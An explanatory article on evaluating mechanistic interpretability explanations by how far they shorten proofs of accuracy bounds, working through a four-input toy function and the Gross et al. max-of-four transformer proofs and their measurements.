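# Judging interpretability explanations by whether they suffice to prove behaviour

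## What does it mean for an explanation to suffice for a proof?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability inspect a trained neural network's internal numbers (its weights and activations) and try to describe, in terms a person can follow, how they produce the network's outputs. Such a description is called a mechanistic explanation. There are many methods for producing these explanations but no settled method for judging them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that an explanation is good to the extent that it lets someone prove a statement about the network's behaviour with less computation than running the network on every possible input.

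### Networks and their explanations

A neural network is a function made of layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that pass from layer to layer are called activations, and they depend on the input. A network that chooses among several answers, such as possible next words, ends by computing a score for each one, called a logit. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

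Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a network, can compute its output for any input and can change any internal value as precisely as they like, yet typically do not know how it performs its task. A full list of the network's multiplications would be accurate but would not help them understand this. A mechanistic explanation offers a shorter description of the algorithm, for instance that a network finds the largest number in a list and copies it. Such a description goes further than predicting outputs, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps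 also match.

Many explanations take the form of a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly produces a given behaviour. The standard check is ablation, in which a researcher overwrites the activations of everything outside the circuit and sees whether the behaviour persists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the usual replacement values: zeros, average activations, or activations that the network produces on other inputs. Critics call zeros arbitrary because such values may never have occurred in training. The other choices avoid that objection, but researchers test all three on a finite sample of inputs, which establishes the result only for those inputs. A circuit can match the network on every sampled input and still differ from it on a nearby one. More elaborate causal tests, which change particular internal values and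 compare the effect with a prediction, usually rely on samples too.

### The proof test

Gross and colleagues replace the sample with a guarantee that covers the whole input distribution. They begin with a property, the precise statement about the network that someone wants to prove. Their properties have the form

E[score(label, M(x))] ≥ b

which says that the network M, averaged over a stated distribution of labelled inputs x, scores at least b. When the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the network's accuracy, and a typical property reads "accuracy is at least 95% on this input distribution".

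A verifier is a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on behaviour. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, state the condition that it has to meet. For accuracy,

V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

must hold for all weights and for every explanation, including mistaken ones. A verifier that meets this condition is sound: it never certifies anything false, whatever explanation it receives.

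A sound verifier never certifies a false bound, whatever explanation it is given. Without this requirement, the best explanation of any network would be the sentence "accuracy is 99.9%", because a verifier could copy the number with almost no computation. It would also certify 99.9% for a network that guesses at random. To be sound, the verifier has to recompute from the weights everything its bound depends on, using the explanation only as a hint about what to compute. Similarly, finding a factor of a large number may take days, but a single division checks a proposed factor and rejects it if it is wrong.

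The result is a proof in the ordinary mathematical sense. Gross and colleagues divide it into two parts: a general argument, written once, that the program's output is a valid bound for any weights, and a record of running the program on the particular network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure the proof's length by the computation the run requires. A proof is compact if checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

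The explanation then receives two scores. The first is tightness, or how close the proved bound comes to the true value, which Gross and colleagues measure by dividing the bound by the true accuracy. The second is the amount of computation needed to check the proof. They count this in single arithmetic operations and also describe how fast it grows with the size of the network and its inputs. This excludes the time researchers spend studying the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, read the two scores as measures of accuracy and simplicity, which usually compete, and hold that a good explanation improves the best available trade-off between them. They also note that the method can grade a mechanistic explanation regardless of how it was found. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper in this line of work, keeps the principle that better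 understanding should allow a shorter proof, although its bounds for a complete language model are still vacuous.

A vacuous bound, such as "accuracy is at least 0%", is true but uninformative. A verifier can return it for any network without looking at the weights, so its proof is as short as a proof can be. Brute force is at the opposite extreme. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives a brute-force proof in a few lines: run the network on every input, count the right answers and divide by the number of inputs. The bound is exact, and all the computation is in running the network. A small network that picks the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, has about 16.8 million possible inputs. In episode *40* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross said that running through them takes a minute or a minute and a half, and that doing the same for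 twenty numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

Bounds between the two extremes can be proved without understanding the network at all. Someone who runs the network on half of the inputs and finds it right on all of them has proved an accuracy of at least 50%. More runs raise the bound in proportion until it reaches the true accuracy. An explanation deserves credit only if it helps prove a higher bound with the same amount of computation.

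### A worked example with four inputs

The function

f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.2x₃ + 0.05x₄

with every input equal to +1 or −1, is small enough to show the whole procedure. It can stand for a network with four weights. The explanation on offer is "it copies the sign of x₁", and the property is that f(x) has the same sign as x₁ on every input.

Brute force evaluates f on all 16 inputs, using four multiplications and three additions for each, or 112 operations in total. The explanation allows a shortcut because it supplies an abstraction, a simpler object that stands in for the network when someone checks a property. Here the abstraction is g(x) = 3x₁, which leaves out the error term 0.1x₂ − 0.2x₃ + 0.05x₄. Each xᵢ is 1 or −1, so the absolute value of the error term is at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.35. Since g(x) is always 3 or −3, an error of that size cannot change its sign, and f must have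 the same sign as x₁ on every input. This check takes two additions and one comparison. With thirty input variables, brute force would need more than a billion runs, while the shortcut would need 28 additions and one comparison.

A general verifier for functions of this kind can use the explanation as a list of terms to keep. It computes the abstraction for each setting of the kept inputs and adds up the absolute values of the remaining weights. It then certifies the settings in which the abstraction has the same sign as x₁ and an absolute value greater than that total.

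| Terms kept | Settings of the kept inputs | Largest possible error | Sign proved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3.35 | no inputs |
| x₂ | 2 | 3.25 | no inputs |
| x₁ | 2 | 0.35 | all inputs |
| x₁ and x₃ | 4 | 0.15 | all inputs |
| all four | 16 | 0 | all inputs |

The proof is vacuous if the explanation keeps nothing and brute force if it keeps everything. (One comparison was enough above because the two settings of x₁ mirror each other.) The row for x₂ illustrates soundness. The explanation there, "it copies the sign of x₂", is false. The verifier takes the weight of 3 from the function itself and finds a possible error of 3.25 against an abstraction of size 0.1, so it returns a true but useless bound of 0%.

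Whether an explanation suffices depends on the property someone wants to prove. The abstraction 3x₁ is enough to prove the sign of f on every input, but it fixes the value of f only to within 0.35 and is always off by at least 0.05. It is also not enough to prove that changing x₃ from −1 to +1 lowers f by 0.4. From 3x₁ and the error bound alone, it follows only that f moves by at most 0.7, up or down. Keeping x₃ as well would prove that f falls by between 0.1 and 0.7. An explanation therefore cannot be scored until the property is stated.

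Adding up the sizes of the omitted terms means assuming the worst about them. When x₁ is +1, the worst case is x₂ = −1, x₃ = +1 and x₄ = −1, which brings f down to 2.65. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, which means setting the unexplained parts of a network to the values that would hurt its performance most. An ordinary ablation sets them to zero, to an average or to sampled values, and it can give a very different result. Suppose that x₁ keeps its weight of 3 but there are thirty other inputs, each with a weight of 0.11. Together they can reach 3.3, enough to overturn the sign, so the verifier that keeps only x₁ certifies nothing. But the sign flips only when at least 29 of the thirty have the opposite sign to x₁, which happens on about one input in 35 million. A test on a million random inputs would most likely find no failure. The verifier is correct not to certify that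 the function always copies the sign of x₁, but its accuracy bound of 0% is far below the true accuracy, which is more than 99.99999%.

Filan asked Gross why a developer should not simply test a model on random inputs. Gross answered that a proof covers edge cases that a random sample may miss. Gross also argued that if a powerful AI system is to produce explanations of networks, its trainers need a target that it cannot satisfy by cheating, and a short proof of a tight bound is hard to fake. Gross was open to replacing some worst-case steps with random sampling, and said that proofs came first partly because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as one. Another school would instead judge explanations by how accurately they estimate average behaviour.

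### From signs to classifiers

The comparison is slightly different for a network with several possible answers, because the error can affect every logit. An abstraction's margin on an input is the difference between its two highest logits. If each of the abstraction's logits is within e of the network's corresponding logit, and the margin is greater than 2e, the network gives the same answer as the abstraction.

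In the worst case, the network's logit for the leading answer is e lower than the abstraction's, and its logit for some other answer is e higher. The lead shrinks by at most 2e, so the leading answer stays the same if the abstraction's lead is more than 2e. If the abstraction's top two logits are 5 and 3, and e is 0.8, the network's logits are at worst 4.2 and 3.8, and the answer is the same. If e is 1.2, they could be 3.8 and 4.2, so the rule can't establish that the network agrees with the abstraction, although it may. The error bound was not doubled in the four-input example because only one number could be wrong, and it was compared with zero, which is fixed.

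Wu and colleagues turn this rule into an accuracy bound for networks trained on an algebraic task. Their verifier builds an idealised network from the explanation. For each input, it computes a lower limit on the idealised network's margin in favour of the correct answer, and an upper limit on the combined error in the correct logit and the worst of the other logits, which is a slightly finer quantity than 2e. The proportion of inputs on which the margin exceeds the error is a guaranteed lower bound on the real network's accuracy. Inputs that fail the comparison count as wrong, even if the network answers them correctly.

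The idea of using a margin to carry a result from a simplified network to the original predates its use in interpretability. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) applies a one-output form of it to linear classifiers. For any fixed input, a classifier with a large margin can lose most of its coefficients at random and, with good probability, still give the same prediction, because its output changes by less than the margin. This was enough for the paper's purpose, which was to predict performance on unseen data, but a sound verifier must guarantee that the prediction stays the same on every input it counts as correct.

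### Proofs from an explanation and proofs about an explanation

Two kinds of theorem that connect a network with its explanation are both called formal guarantees. A proof from an explanation shows something about the network alone, such as "f has the sign of x₁" or "accuracy is at least 95%", and uses the explanation to reduce the computation needed. A proof about an explanation shows that the explanation agrees with the network, and may still require analysing the whole network.

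Hadad and colleagues give proofs about explanations. They check whether a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output at every point of a continuous region of inputs. To do this, they combine the circuit and the full network into one network, with both receiving the same input, and run an existing neural network verifier on it. If the check succeeds, it gives a stronger guarantee of agreement than testing any sample of inputs could. But the combined network is larger than the original, so using the circuit does not reduce the computation needed for verification.

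Theory suggests that such comparisons will take a lot of computation. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that deciding whether two networks always give the same top answer over a region is coNP-complete, for networks whose nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm for coNP-complete problems grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Verifying a property of a single such network is comparably hard. Proving that an explanation always agrees with the network, before using it to prove the property, could therefore take as much computation as proving the property directly.

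A proof from an explanation still has to compare the explanation with the network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) splits a proof into two modules. The first shows that the property holds for a simplified network, and the second shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do, so the property also holds for the original. In the four-input example, the first module is the observation that 3x₁ is always 3 away from zero and has the same sign as x₁. The second is the sum 0.35, which limits how much the explanation and the network can disagree. This second module is a small proof about the explanation, and it was easy because it only had to show that the disagreement is small enough for the property to hold, using a limit that anyone can read off the weights.

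In a real network, it can be hard to find an error bound that is both quick to compute and small enough. Wu and colleagues observe that the obvious ways of computing the margins and bounding the errors each take as long as brute force, up to a constant factor. Their explanation reduced the computation needed for the margins by revealing a symmetry that lets a single run of the idealised network cover all inputs. To bound the errors, they needed a separate inequality that does not require comparing the two networks input by input.

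## How is an explanation turned into a proof?

The four-input function needed a single error bound, which anyone could add up from its weights. Gross and colleagues applied the same procedure to a trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Theirs is tiny and was trained only to output the largest of four numbers. They wrote a series of proofs about its accuracy, each requiring less computation than the last, and each reduction relies on a particular claim about how the network works.

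### The network

An input is a sequence of four tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63. The network computes 64 logits, one for each possible answer. Gross's slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example 40, 62, 3, 0. The logit is 32.6 for 62, 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63, so the network correctly answers 62. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, or less than 2.5% of all possible sequences. The networks' average accuracy over all possible sequences is 99.92%.

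The network begins by replacing each token with a vector, here a list of 32 numbers, and adding a second vector that depends on the token's position in the sequence. A component called an attention head then combines information from the four positions. It computes a query vector from the last position and a key vector from every position. Multiplying the query by a key entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by √32 gives that position's attention score. A function called softmax turns the four scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

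wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄))

The head also computes a value vector for each position and averages the value vectors using these weights. The network multiplies this average by another matrix, adds the result to the last position's own vector, and converts the sum into logits. The network has only one layer and one head, and softmax is its only nonlinear step.

### Three paths through the network

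All the other steps are linear, so their matrices can be multiplied together in advance. This splits the computation into three paths:

logits = w₁·OV(1) + w₂·OV(2) + w₃·OV(3) + w₄·OV(4) + direct

The QK (query-key) circuit produces the attention scores, which determine the weights w. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what each position adds to the logits if it receives weight. The direct path carries information from the final token to the logits, bypassing the attention head. Gross and colleagues also separate the effect of a token's value from that of its position, which gives five tables of numbers.

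| Table | Size | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| QK, token part | 64 × 64 | the score of one token when another is the final token |
| QK, position part | 64 × 4 | the adjustment to that score for each position |
| OV, token part | 64 × 64 | what a token adds to each logit |
| OV, position part | 4 × 64 | what a position adds to each logit |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | what the final token adds to each logit by itself |

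### The explanation

Gross and colleagues inspected these tables in one network, then checked their findings on all 151. Their explanation is that the attention head gives larger tokens more weight and copies the tokens that receive that weight.

The token part of the QK circuit supports the claim about weight. A token's score hardly depends on which token comes last, and it rises by an average of 1.236 when the token increases by 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each step up multiplies the weight by exp(1.236), or about 3.44. In the sequence 61, 62, 3, 0, the token 62 receives about 77% of the weight and 61 receives almost all the rest. In the sequence 61, 61, 61, 62, the token 62 receives only about 53%, and the three copies of 61 share the rest.

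The token part of the OV circuit supports the claim about copying. A token usually adds more to its own logit than to any other, by an average of 21.7. This fails for the smallest tokens, roughly 0 to 6, but only about one in 7,000 sequences consists entirely of those seven tokens, so the failure has little effect on accuracy. The remaining three tables have small entries and are considered unimportant in the explanation.

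### A theorem for all weights and a computation for one network

Gross and colleagues call the verifier C and the general argument behind it Q. For accuracy, Q proves that

for all weights M′: C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′

Q covers all possible weights, so the team could run the same verifier on all 151 networks without proving anything new. The claims about weight and copying guided the design of C, but Q doesn't depend on them being true.

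In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that the team wrote C as an ordinary program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and proved Q with pen and paper. A proof assistant, software that checks every logical step, could handle both. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck in applying the method to larger models.

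The length of the record of running C can stand in for the length of the whole proof, because C has to process the network's weights, and these alone take up much more space than any reasonable version of Q. In some proof languages, a short text can make the checker run a long computation, so length is measured in checking steps instead of symbols.

These proofs fall short of complete formal proofs in one respect. Q is about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. A complete proof would also need to bound the rounding errors in the network and in C. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods will be enough to do this, but leave it to future work.

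### Brute force

Brute force runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. Q takes one line in this case, because the number that C returns is the accuracy by definition. Each additional token in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64.

### Worst cases for groups of inputs

A proof shorter than brute force, which checks every sequence separately, has to handle many sequences at once. In a companion post, Gross and colleagues describe sorting the inputs into groups and, for each group, using an easily computed stand-in for the network's behaviour that is at least as bad as the network's worst result in the group. If the stand-in still gives the right answer, the verifier counts every sequence in the group as correct. Otherwise it counts them all as wrong, even if the network answers most of them correctly.

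The position part of the QK circuit shows how pessimal ablation differs from ordinary ablation. When Gross and colleagues set this part to zero, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is good evidence that token order hardly matters, but it was measured on an altered network, and a theorem about the original network has to account for its actual position scores. The verifier therefore reads these scores from the weights and assumes that the tokens in each group are in the order that makes the scores most harmful.

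The assumed worst case may be an impossible input. For the position part of the OV circuit, the verifier picks the position with the most harmful contribution and gives it all the weight, but it uses quite different weights for the token part. No sequence could produce both sets of weights. Gross and colleagues call such a combination a relaxed input. Their theorems require that for every real input there is a relaxed input on which the verifier's score is no higher than the network's. They prove that a small set of relaxed inputs always includes the worst ones, so C only has to check that set. Relaxing the inputs further can reduce the number of checks, but the verifier then rejects more sequences that the network gets right.

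### The cubic proof

The simplest worst case for an attention head is too pessimistic. The head's output is a weighted average, which can never exceed its largest term, so a verifier could assume that the most harmful token receives all the weight. But then the largest token would receive none, the stand-in would always answer wrongly, and the bound would be 0%. A useful proof has to account for how the tokens determine the weights.

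Gross and colleagues use pure sequences, which contain at most three different tokens: the largest token, the final token, and one other token that is smaller than the largest and may repeat. The sequence 19, 18, 20, 7 is not pure. Its pure versions keep 20 and 7 in place and fill the other positions with copies of either 19 or 18, giving 19, 19, 20, 7 and 18, 18, 20, 7. Their theorem implies that if the network answers all the pure versions correctly, it also answers the original correctly.

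A short calculation shows why, if the position part of the OV circuit is left aside. Fix the largest token, the final token and some wrong answer r. Let v(t) be the amount by which the OV contribution of token t favours r over the right answer, and let u be the corresponding amount for the direct path. The logit of r is at least as high as the logit of the right answer if

u + w₁v(t₁) + w₂v(t₂) + w₃v(t₃) + w₄v(t₄) ≥ 0

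The weights add up to 1 and share the same positive denominator. Multiplying through by that denominator gives an equivalent condition:

exp(s₁)(v(t₁) + u) + … + exp(s₄)(v(t₄) + u) ≥ 0

Each position now contributes a separate term that depends only on its own token and the final token, which is fixed. The free positions are those that hold neither the largest token nor the final one. Of the tokens in these positions, the same one makes the term largest at every free position, because a position's score only multiplies the term by a positive factor. Copying that token into all the free positions cannot lower the sum. So if the network answered the original sequence with r, it would also fail on this pure version.

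The argument would fail if it included the position part of the OV circuit, because the most harmful token could then vary from one position to another. The verifier therefore assumes the worst case for that part separately. Gross and colleagues call the property behind this argument the convexity of softmax. In their version, if two positions hold tokens x and y, the sequence's score always lies between its score with x in both positions and its score with y in both.

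Suppose, for example, that every token adds 22 more to its own logit than to any other, that the direct path adds nothing, and that each step up in token size multiplies the weight by 3.44. Consider the sequence 19, 18, 5, 20 and the wrong answer 19. If the weight of 20 is set to 1, the weight of 19 is about 0.29. The token 20 then contributes −22 to the sum, and 19 contributes 0.29 × 22, or about 6.4. The tokens 18 and 5 add equally to the logits of 19 and 20, so they contribute nothing, and the total is −15.6. The worst pure version is 19, 19, 19, 20, with a total of −22 + 19.2 = −2.8. This is still negative, so the model cannot answer 19 on any sequence whose free positions hold only these three tokens. The verifier checks the other wrong answers in the same way.

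The verifier then counts how many sequences it has covered. If the final token is 20 and the other three are smaller, each of those three has 20 candidates, which gives 8,000 possible sequences. Twenty checks on pure sequences cover all of them. If 18 of the 20 candidates pass, the network is correct on every sequence whose three smaller tokens all come from those 18, which is 18³ = 5,832 sequences. The verifier counts the other 2,168 as wrong.

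The order of the tokens could add more cases, because the three positions before the last allow up to six arrangements. Gross and colleagues prove that checking two extreme arrangements is enough. One puts the smaller tokens where the position scores are highest, and the other puts them where the scores are lowest. This leaves about 64³ × 4 = 1,048,576 cases. The verifier computes the five tables once and reuses them, so each case also takes much less computation than a full run of the network. The gain is larger for longer sequences. With twenty tokens, brute force would check 64²⁰ sequences, while this method needs about 5.2 million cases. The proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

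The convexity theorem holds for every network with this architecture, including one with random weights. Getting a good bound from it requires the explanation. For the trained networks, that bound averages about 95%. Gross told Filan that this step requires only the insight that the network finds the right answer by attending to a single token. Everything else can go into the error term. The claim that position hardly matters also helps, because it means that assuming the worst order loses little accuracy.

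### Treating small tokens together

For the next proofs, Gross first limited the verifier's computation, for instance by requiring that it grow no faster than the square of the number of possible tokens. The verifier can then no longer check every combination of largest token, final token and third token.

The explanation suggests a way to drop the third token from the list of cases. Since weight falls quickly as tokens get smaller, the exact value of a token well below the largest should make little difference. The verifier therefore uses a gap g and treats all tokens at least g below the largest as one group. It assumes that the smaller tokens draw as much weight as any token in the group could, and that their OV contribution is as harmful as any in the group. These two worst cases may come from different tokens. If the answer is still right under these assumptions, every sequence whose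 smaller tokens all come from the group is correct. The verifier counts sequences with a smaller token less than g below the largest as wrong.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the OV contribution of the largest token usually favours the right answer by at least 7. A smaller token's contribution typically favours some wrong answer by about 43 in the worst case, but it has less weight. Each step below the largest token divides this harm by about 3.44. One step below, the harm is about 12.5, which could still overturn the answer, but it falls to about 3.6 at two steps and 1.1 at three. Gross and colleagues mostly use gaps of 1 to 5 below the largest token, which means giving up on about 6.9% of all sequences. The number of cases falls to about 65,000 by Gross's count.

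Finding the best gap for each case by the obvious method takes longer than the brute-force proof. This doesn't make the proof longer, because someone can find the gaps in advance and supply them as a table. The verifier only has to confirm that each gap in the table works.

This saving relies on two parts of the explanation, that weight rises with token size and that it hardly depends on the final token. The rise doesn't have to follow a particular formula, because the verifier uses the network's actual scores. Irregular scores would only make the bound worse.

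### The mean+diff trick

Even after the third token is dropped, other steps still combine three variables. To compare the right answer with a wrong one, the verifier must add the direct path's contribution, which depends on the final token and the answer, to the OV contribution, which depends on the largest token and the answer. Checking every combination of final token, largest token and answer would again take about 64³ steps.

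In general, the verifier needs a lower limit on f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. It could find the minimum of f and the minimum of g separately and add them. But the two minima may occur at different values of y, and then the sum describes a situation that can't arise. The mean+diff trick avoids most of this loss by moving the average of f over x, written f̄(y), from one part to the other:

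min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

Each minimum on the right involves only two variables. The inequality holds for any functions because the two brackets on the right add up to the bracket on the left, and the verifier minimises them separately. The bound is good when f changes little with x. The following numerical example, with two possible values for each variable, illustrates this.

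| y | f(x, y) for the two values of x | f̄(y) | g(y, z) for the two values of z | Smallest f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 11 | 10 | −9 and −8 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 and 2 | 0 | 3 and 4 | 1 |

The true minimum of f + g is 0. Adding the separate minima of f and g gives a bound of −2 + (−9) = −11. With the trick, the smallest value of f̄ + g is 10 − 9 = 1 and the smallest value of f − f̄ is −2, so the bound is −1. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one were f + g plus a fixed 5. The verifier would certify the answer with the trick, because the bound on the lead would be 4, and reject it without the trick, because the bound would be −6.

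The trick works well on the direct path because the path's contribution hardly varies with the final token. Without the trick, the average bound of the basic sub-cubic proof drops by about half. Gross and colleagues also infer that a table depends little on the final token when replacing the table with its average over final tokens barely affects the bound.

### Replacing the query-key table

The verifier still has to compute the tables. The token part of the QK circuit has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and is the product of four smaller matrices: the token vectors, the query matrix, the key matrix and the token vectors again. Multiplying them takes a lot of computation when there are many possible tokens.

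The explanation offers a shortcut because the table is close to rank one. In a rank-one table, every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so 128 numbers describe all 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition splits any table into rank-one parts of decreasing size. In these networks, the largest part of the QK table is about 620 times the size of the next. The row numbers of this largest part, one for each possible final token, are nearly equal, and its column numbers rise with the size of the token being scored. This makes precise the claim that the score depends on a token's size and hardly on the final token.

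The verifier can compute the rank-one part with little computation, but it also needs a bound on the remainder. Gross and colleagues make the remainder small by removing the one or two largest parts from each of the four matrices and handling them separately. The error term is the product of what is left, and its entries look like noise. The verifier has to bound their effect without multiplying out the four matrices.

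### The max row-diff trick

Adding the same number to all four attention scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. The verifier therefore needs to know how far apart two entries in the same row of the error table can be. For a product of two matrices A and B, the max row-diff trick gives the limit

max over r, i, j of [(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ] ≤ max over r of Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (largest entry − smallest entry in row k of B)

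Suppose that A has the single row (2, −1), and that the rows of B are (1, 3) and (4, 5). The product AB is (−2, 1), so the true difference is 3. The rows of B have spreads of 2 and 1, so the trick gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. It overestimates because it adds up the largest difference each row of B could contribute, even if those contributions involve different columns or have opposite signs. But it needs less computation, because the verifier computes each spread only once. Multiplying a 64 × 32 matrix by a 32 × 64 matrix in full takes 131,072 multiplications of single numbers, while the trick takes 2,048 and one pass through the entries of B.

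In the closely studied network, the largest difference within a row of the error table is about 1.85, and the best limit from this trick is 5.67. The network divides its scores by √32, which reduces the limit to about 1.0. The verifier subtracts this from the largest token's lead, so the lead shrinks by slightly less than the 1.24 that separates the scores of neighbouring tokens. A token three steps below the largest is normally about 3.7 behind in score, but the verifier can rely on a lead of only 2.7. The guaranteed ratio between the two tokens' weights therefore falls from about 41 to about 15.

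The same approach works for the direct path, which is also close to a low-rank table. Gross and colleagues combined five ways of handling the direct path with ten ways of handling the attention error, and tried each combination with and without the mean+diff trick in the final step. This gave 100 sub-cubic proofs, in addition to the cubic proof and brute force. In some of the sub-cubic proofs, the verifier applies the max row-diff trick repeatedly along the whole chain of matrices and never multiplies any two in full, which makes the resulting limits much looser.

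None of these methods worked on the token part of the OV circuit. It copies 64 different tokens, so a single rank-one part can't replace it, and every one of the 102 proofs that doesn't rely on brute force still multiplies out its full table. Gross and colleagues attribute the need for this computation partly to a gap in their explanation. They knew that the OV circuit copies tokens, but not how it copies 64 of them through vectors of only 32 numbers.

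## Do better explanations give shorter proofs and tighter bounds?

Gross and colleagues ran all 102 proof strategies on each of their 151 networks. They used the results to examine whether shorter proofs need more understanding of the network, and whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound among proofs of the same length.

### The measurements

The table below gives the average accuracy that each main type of proof guarantees. The last two columns are rounded to the nearest power of two. In the low-rank proofs, the verifier replaces a matrix with a simpler one and bounds the remainder. In the quadratic proofs, it bounds the remainder without multiplying any two matrices in full.

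| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, no mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
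| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

Proving an accuracy of 95% without any understanding of the network would take about 95% of the brute-force operations. By these estimates, the cubic proof does this with about four million times fewer operations. The brute-force estimate looks too high, because it implies eight million operations per sequence for a network with 8,320 weights. A direct count of the arithmetic gives a total nearer 2⁴⁰, which would still make the cubic proof more than 30,000 times shorter.

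The next step, from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic one, is a worse trade-off. It makes the proof 16 times shorter but lowers the bound by 25 percentage points. The remaining proofs lose more accuracy and are barely shorter at this size.

Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, 151 in each of four other settings, and used the same proof strategies. They could not run every input through these networks, so they estimated the true accuracy from weighted samples.

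| Numbers in the list | Possible tokens | Estimated accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Quadratic QK and direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% | 39.0% |
| 10 | 128 | 99.7% | 88.2% | 62.2% | 38.4% |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% | 32.1% |

The cubic bound falls slowly as the lists get longer, and the proof still runs in under two minutes. Brute force on twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, an estimated 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Gross therefore greatly understated the compute needed when he told Filan that it would roughly match the training of GPT-4.

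### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour in full, if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were true. The total comes from adding up the dimensions of the parts of the computation that the proof treats as black boxes. For example, a black box that turns each of 64 tokens into two numbers has 128 dimensions.

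Brute force treats the whole network as a black box that maps each of 64⁴ sequences to 64 logits, which leaves 64⁵, or 2³⁰, unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof works from the five tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or roughly 2¹⁴.

Across all the proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to use fewer operations. Gross and colleagues call this correlation "suggestive" and describe the evidence that understanding shortens proofs as preliminary. Gross made a stronger claim when he told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network.

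The data give this stronger claim limited support. Most of the correlation comes from two jumps, from brute force to the cubic proof and from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic proofs. Every sub-cubic type in the table takes 2²¹ or 2²² operations, and the correlation disappears within that group. The low-rank QK proof has fewer unexplained dimensions than the basic sub-cubic proof but takes slightly more operations. Treating the direct path as low-rank too raises the number of unexplained dimensions from 2¹² to 2¹³, even though the proof then uses more of the explanation.

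The low-rank proofs were meant to save computation by not multiplying out the QK table. For v possible tokens and vectors of d numbers, this replaces a step that grows with v²d with one that grows with vd². With v = 64 and d = 32, the saving is only a factor of two, and the verifier also has to check that the singular value decomposition it receives is correct. The low-rank proofs still didn't take noticeably less computation when the number of tokens was doubled to 128. The saving on the QK table would be much greater with the roughly 50,000 tokens of a large language model, but all of these proofs still use v²d operations on the OV table. Until someone finds a shorter way to handle that table, the computation for the whole proof will grow at that rate, however the QK table is handled.

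The two measures also overlap by design, so some correlation between them was likely. Unexplained dimensions count what the proof has to check by enumeration, and enumeration takes up much of the computation.

The largest drop, from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁴, comes from writing the network as five tables, which works for any network with this architecture. An untrained network with random weights would have the same 2¹⁴ unexplained dimensions. Most of what the measure counts as understanding is therefore knowledge of the architecture rather than of what training produced.

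The step from cubic to sub-cubic is better evidence, because there the verifier relies on facts about the trained weights: larger tokens get more attention, and the final token hardly affects this. Without such facts, proofs this short tend to give bounds near 0%. But this is one step on one task, by a team that was looking for proofs through understanding. An automated search might still find an equally short proof that nobody can interpret.

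Gross and colleagues also argue the converse, that short proofs provide understanding. They can run many verifiers on a network and see which gives the best bound. For example, if subtracting an average over final tokens improves the bound on the direct path, the token vectors must share a component that affects the logits. One can learn about a network this way, although they concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

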